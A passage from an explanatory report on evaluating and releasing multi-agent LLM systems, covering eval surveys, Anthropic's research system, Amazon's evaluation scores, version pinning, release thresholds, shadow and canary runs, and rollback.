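| Respondents | 31 who described deployed systems and answered the question | Organisations that run evals |
| Use human review | 74% | 59.8% |
| Use LLM judges | 52% | 53.3% |

LangChain's respondents were more likely to record what their agents did than to evaluate it. About 89% had some way of observing their agents, and 62% could inspect individual steps and tool calls. Only 52.4% ran evaluations on test sets, and 37.3% evaluated live runs. Even among those with agents in production, 22.8% did no evaluation. A team that records runs without evaluating them could have a complete trace of the heat-pump run and not find out that the report was wrong.

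LangChain's 52.4% seems to conflict with the interviews, in which only a quarter of teams had a benchmark. Definitions may explain part of the difference, because a team could count 20 test questions without expected answers as an eval but not as a formal benchmark. The samples also differ. About half of LangChain's respondents worked at companies with fewer than 100 people, and 63% worked in technology.

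In LangChain's earlier survey, *State of AI Agents*, 39.8% of respondents named offline evaluation and 32.5% named online evaluation. Both figures were higher in the later survey, but the two surveys did not follow the same organisations, so some of the increase could reflect differences in who chose to respond.

Inngest's *2026 durable execution benchmark report* (2026) found that only 19% of surveyed teams with AI workflows in production were very confident of handling two to three times their current scale. Teams were three times as likely to report confidence if they used workflow tools with built-in observability, ran evals and diagnosed failures quickly. Inngest sells software for running long workflows, so it has a commercial interest in that result. The survey also measured only confidence, which can be high in a team that has not looked for problems.

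Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses telemetry from more than 1,000 customers instead of self-reports, so its data does not depend on anyone's memory. However, the data covers only companies that bought Datadog's monitoring products and, like other data on service health, cannot show whether a report is sound.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a smaller study, helps explain why evaluation lags behind. Thirteen participants had tried automated tests such as leaderboards, word-overlap scores and LLM judges, but often found them "bordering on useless" for their own products. Eleven were turning informal checks into reusable ones, though most had not finished. One participant noted what they liked or disliked about outputs, then turned those notes into criteria. A tester uneasy about the heat-pump comparison could likewise write a criterion that both figures must count the same kind of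 unit.

### Anthropic's account of its research system

Anthropic's June 2025 account describes a system much like the research assistant. A Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research evaluation. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by dividing the companies among its workers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

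Anthropic did not publish the two scores behind its 90.2% figure or the number of tasks. If the figure is a relative gain in success rate, the single agent succeeded on at most 52.6% of tasks (100 / 1.902). Rises from 10% to 19% and from 50% to 95% would both fit the figure.

The account itself suggests that higher token use explains much of the gain. Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. Single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. Without a comparison at equal token use, we can't tell how much of the 90.2% gain came from teamwork. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 also improved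 performance more than doubling the token budget on Sonnet 3.7 did. In Jarmak's terms, the 90.2% is at best directional evidence that teams help with broad searches.

The account is more useful as a description of how the developers worked. They began with about 20 queries and then used an LLM judge to grade hundreds of reports. The judge gave each report a score from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail grade. It worked especially well on questions with a clear answer, such as which three drug companies spend the most on research.

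Human testers found system failures and invented answers to unusual questions. They also found that the agents preferred content farms as sources, and adding advice on source quality to the agents' instructions helped with this. The developers watched the agents work step by step and saw them keep searching after they had enough results, write overly long queries and choose the wrong tools.

Some early versions started 50 workers for a simple question, so the developers set rules for how many agents and tool calls to use. A simple fact gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison may get two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may get more than ten workers. Under these rules, the heat-pump request would get about as many workers as the research assistant gave it.

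Users of the live system complained that the agents missed obvious information, and the developers could not see why. Full tracing let them tell whether the cause was a bad query, a poor source or a failed tool. To protect privacy, they monitored the agents' decisions and the structure of their interactions without reading individual conversations. This monitoring could detect a German worker agent that stopped after one search, but not the lost footnote.

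Anthropic's later guide to evals instead recommends a separate judge for each criterion and tasks drawn from recorded failures. Coordination also differed in the company's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, where the agents shared a map of the whole project. In the 2025 system, workers could not coordinate with one another, and the lead agent waited for each group of them to finish. Neither the guide nor the proof shows that the research system's own tests have changed, because the guide is advice to other developers and the proof was a different kind of task.

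### Amazon's scores for teamwork

AWS's *Evaluating AI agents* (2026) describes how teams at Amazon, which has built thousands of agents since 2025, evaluate them in three layers. The bottom layer compares the underlying models. The middle layer tests abilities such as planning, memory and tool choice. The top layer covers the final response, safety, cost and the effect on customers.

Amazon's shopping assistant has access to hundreds or thousands of tools, too many for people to write test cases by hand. Instead, a model generates the test cases from logs of past tool use, and they check whether the agent picks the right tool and gives it the right inputs. For customer service, simulated customers are used to test whether the lead agent recognises what a customer wants and sends the request to the right specialist agent.

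Amazon uses three further scores for systems such as its seller assistant, in which a lead agent divides work among specialist agents. The planning score measures whether the lead agent assigns subtasks successfully. The communication score covers the messages that agents exchange to complete the subtasks. The collaboration success rate is the percentage of subtasks that succeed.

The heat-pump run would probably do well on all three. The lead agent gave each country to a suitable worker, and each worker found the figure it was asked for and reported back. The false comparison would lower a score only if someone had defined the German subtask to include identifying what the figure counts. Amazon acknowledges that automated scores can miss unexpected interactions. It has people review how the agents communicate, whether the lead agent divides the work sensibly, and what happens when two agents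 give contradictory advice.

The account contains no results from before and after these evaluations, and it promotes Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations, which AWS sells. It corroborates that a large company finds the scores worth collecting, but it provides no evidence that a higher collaboration score leads to better results for customers.

### Fixing the version that users will get

To release the same system that passed its tests, a developer has to know exactly what that system contained. Microsoft defines an agent version as a fixed bundle of a model, instructions, tools and configuration. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* adds permissions and approval policies to that list. A release of the research assistant also has to specify which versions of its six agents belong together, since many of their parts can change without a code change.

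| Part of the release | Example | How it could change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The writer's exact model version | The provider points a general model name to a newer version |
| Instructions | The template for the lead agent's briefs | A colleague edits it on a web page |
| Tool | The search engine's result format | The search company shortens its extracts |
| Permissions | The sites that workers may open | Security software blocks a statistics office |
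| Limits | Two correction requests per report | Someone raises the limit during an outage and forgets to restore it |

Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (October 2026) explains why the order of release steps matters. On the company's platform for hosted agents, users get the latest version by default, so creating a new version can put it into live use. The developer should first pin live traffic to the current version so that users keep receiving it. The developer then creates the candidate, records its exact version number, tests that version and, after approval, promotes the recorded number. Asking for "the latest" at that point could release a version that a colleague created after the tests.

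According to Microsoft's documentation, once an agent is pinned, new versions do not change what users get. Developers can also mark a version as a draft, which keeps it from becoming "the latest", according to Microsoft's technical reference.

*The deployment succeeded but I deployed the wrong agent* (Bruno, 2026) describes a deployment with no login failures, crashes or model errors. But when asked who it was, the agent said it was ChatGPT instead of giving the identity in its source code. Bruno had deployed an old or otherwise wrong revision of the code, and agents written in two other programming languages had the same problem. The research assistant's developer could guard against this by having every agent write its version number into the trace, then checking one live request after each deployment.

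A company that operates in several regions has to repeat these checks in each, because models, tools and settings can differ. Microsoft's October account draws on several production systems, but it uses a generalised example and is written for customers of Microsoft's own platform. It gives good reasons for the order of the steps but does not measure how many faulty releases they prevent.

Pinning a model is also only a temporary solution. Microsoft notes that providers eventually retire old versions, so customers have to test a new one and switch to it before the deadline. Pan and colleagues found teams running old models alongside new ones because an upgrade had broken their agents' workflows.

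### Deciding whether a candidate may go out

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a release rule for a multi-agent marketing assistant. Each new version answers a bank of questions, and software promotes it only if it meets five thresholds:

| Measure | Threshold for release |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected fault | At least 80% |
| Research conversations in which the system kept the context | At least 90% |
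| Time exceeded by the slowest 5% of responses | Less than 15 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% |
| Answers with evidence, where the task requires it | At least 80% |

The software rejects a version if a percentage falls below 70% of its threshold. Engineers review results between that level and the threshold. For evidence, the threshold is 80%, so the software rejects versions that score below 56% (0.70 × 80%).

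Over four weeks, Maiorano applied the rule in 38 test runs covering more than 20 releases. The rule rejected two versions, both because evidence was missing, and would have promoted both if it had not included a threshold for evidence. All the tests took place before live use, so they do not show that the two versions would have harmed users.

Maiorano also compared the rule with an LLM judge on 60 cases. They agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.13), partly because the judge was given only the response and so could not detect that it was slow or came from the wrong agent. The judge also found content problems that the rule had missed. This is a reason to use both kinds of check on the research assistant, but the thresholds would not carry over. A 15-second limit would block every heat-pump report, and a limit based on five-minute runs would be too long to be useful for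 a chat assistant.

Running a large eval suite before every release is slow and expensive. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied ways to shorten the suite for a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Using 574 past runs of the agent's benchmark, they developed each method on earlier runs and tested it on later ones. The most accurate method chose each question based on the agent's previous answers. With 200 questions, or 38.5% of a full run, its estimate differed from the full score by 1.03 percentage points on average.

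She and Lin nevertheless adopted a simpler method, a fixed set of questions with a balanced mix of difficulty. The method also worked for five other families of agents without readjustment. This is strong evidence that a shorter test can closely reproduce this benchmark's full score. It does not show that the full score predicts user satisfaction, and a one-point error could hide a one-point drop in quality.

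A full test is more prudent when changing models. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a company that keeps separate baseline scores for each model and runs its entire test suite before switching models.

### Shadow runs and gradual release

A shadow run sends a copy of a live request to the new version and records its output, while the user sees only the old version's answer. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) lists shadow runs as one way to learn how a system behaves on real requests before anyone depends on it. A canary release then gives the new version to a small share of users.

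Suppose the research assistant receives 10,000 requests a day, and the developer copies 500 of them to a new version. At $0.41 a run, these shadow runs cost $205 a day. Because both versions answer the same requests, about 460 requests would be enough to detect the five-point gain in the earlier example of paired tests. The team could collect that many in one day, if it could grade them all.

Shadow runs don't show the developer how users react to the new version's reports, because nobody reads them. The extra runs also count towards the account's rate limit and could slow down live requests. The shadow copy must not act on the world, because if it could send email, for example, the recipient might get two messages. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends shadow runs or human approval for agents that can change records, but shadow runs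 are safe only if the copy's tools cannot make those changes. An agent that only reads and summarises can go straight to a canary release.

The customer-support company starts new versions at 1% to 5% of traffic while watching measures such as errors and transfers to human staff. For the research assistant, 5% would be 500 runs a day. What the developer can learn from them depends on the fault:

| Change in the new version | Canary runs needed | Time at 500 runs a day |
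|---|---|---|
| Software errors rise from 1% to 5% | About 280 | About half a day |
| Sound reports fall from 80% to 75% | About 1,090 | Just over two days |

These numbers hold if the developer grades as many runs of the old version as of the new one and wants an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the developer graded only 1% of canary runs, the second test would take more than 200 days. A first day without a serious fault is weak evidence that a release is safe, because a fault that affects one run in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of occurring in a day's 500 runs.

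The canary users should be a random sample. Pan and colleagues found that teams often release to their own employees first, which limits the harm from mistakes. But employees may ask easier questions than customers, so the developer cannot directly compare employees' results on the new version with customers' results on the old one.

The developer also needs to decide in advance what will stop the release and who may stop it. For the research assistant, the software could halt the release automatically if errors reach 5% or any worker opens a private file without permission, and an engineer on duty could halt it for any other reason. None of these accounts compares gradual releases with immediate ones. The main argument for gradual releases is that a fault that reaches 5% of users for a day affects fewer people than one that reaches everybody.

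### Keeping old and new versions running

Anthropic updates its agents through what it calls rainbow deployments, which gradually move traffic to the new version while the old one keeps running. It does this because agents may be anywhere in a long task when the new version arrives, whereas an update to ordinary web software can often wait a second or two for current requests to finish.

For a team of agents, this also avoids mixing old and new versions in one run. If the developer replaces the six agents one at a time, a run might start with the old lead agent and finish with the new writer. With two versions of each agent, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, and the developer has probably tested only two. For example, a new lead agent might send the writer an outline with definitions in a separate field, and the old writer might ignore that field.

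The simplest remedy is to choose the release when a run begins and pass its identifier with every handoff. The software can then send each task to an agent from the same release. It should also record the identifier in the trace so that the developer can compare releases and find any run that mixed them.

If a system receives 10,000 requests a day and each takes five minutes, Little's law gives about 35 runs in progress at any moment. When the developer sends all new requests to the new version, those 35 continue on the old one. Most will finish within minutes, but the old version has to stay available until the slowest does. The developer faces a harder choice when a user returns an hour later with another question about heat pumps. The developer can keep that conversation on the old release or test whether the new one can read the notes the old agents saved.

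### Rolling back a release

To roll back to the previous release, the developer should restore the whole matching set of versions, as *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* advises for models and the data they depend on. Restoring only the lead agent could leave it sending old-style outlines to a writer agent that expects the new format. The developer should also restore the matching stored data, because the old release may not be able to read notes or cached pages that the new one saved.

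This is possible only if the old release still works. The provider may have retired its model, or a tool may have changed since the release last ran. The developer can keep the old release running throughout the gradual release and test it regularly on a few requests. Microsoft recommends rehearsing recovery and notes that recovering the data is not enough if people cannot resume their work.

A rollback also does not undo what the agents have already done. If the new version sent 300 reports with the false heat-pump comparison, restoring the old version would prevent further ones but leave those 300 users misinformed. The developer would have to find the affected runs by their release identifier and send corrections. For an agent that issues refunds or changes bookings, the developer needs a procedure for reversing each kind of action, although some actions cannot be reversed.

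*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends recording both versions, when the canary release started and ended, how many requests it handled, the measurements and alerts, the reason for any rollback, and any corrective actions. If companies published these records for every release, including successful ones, outsiders could begin to estimate how often gradual release catches a fault before it reaches everyone.
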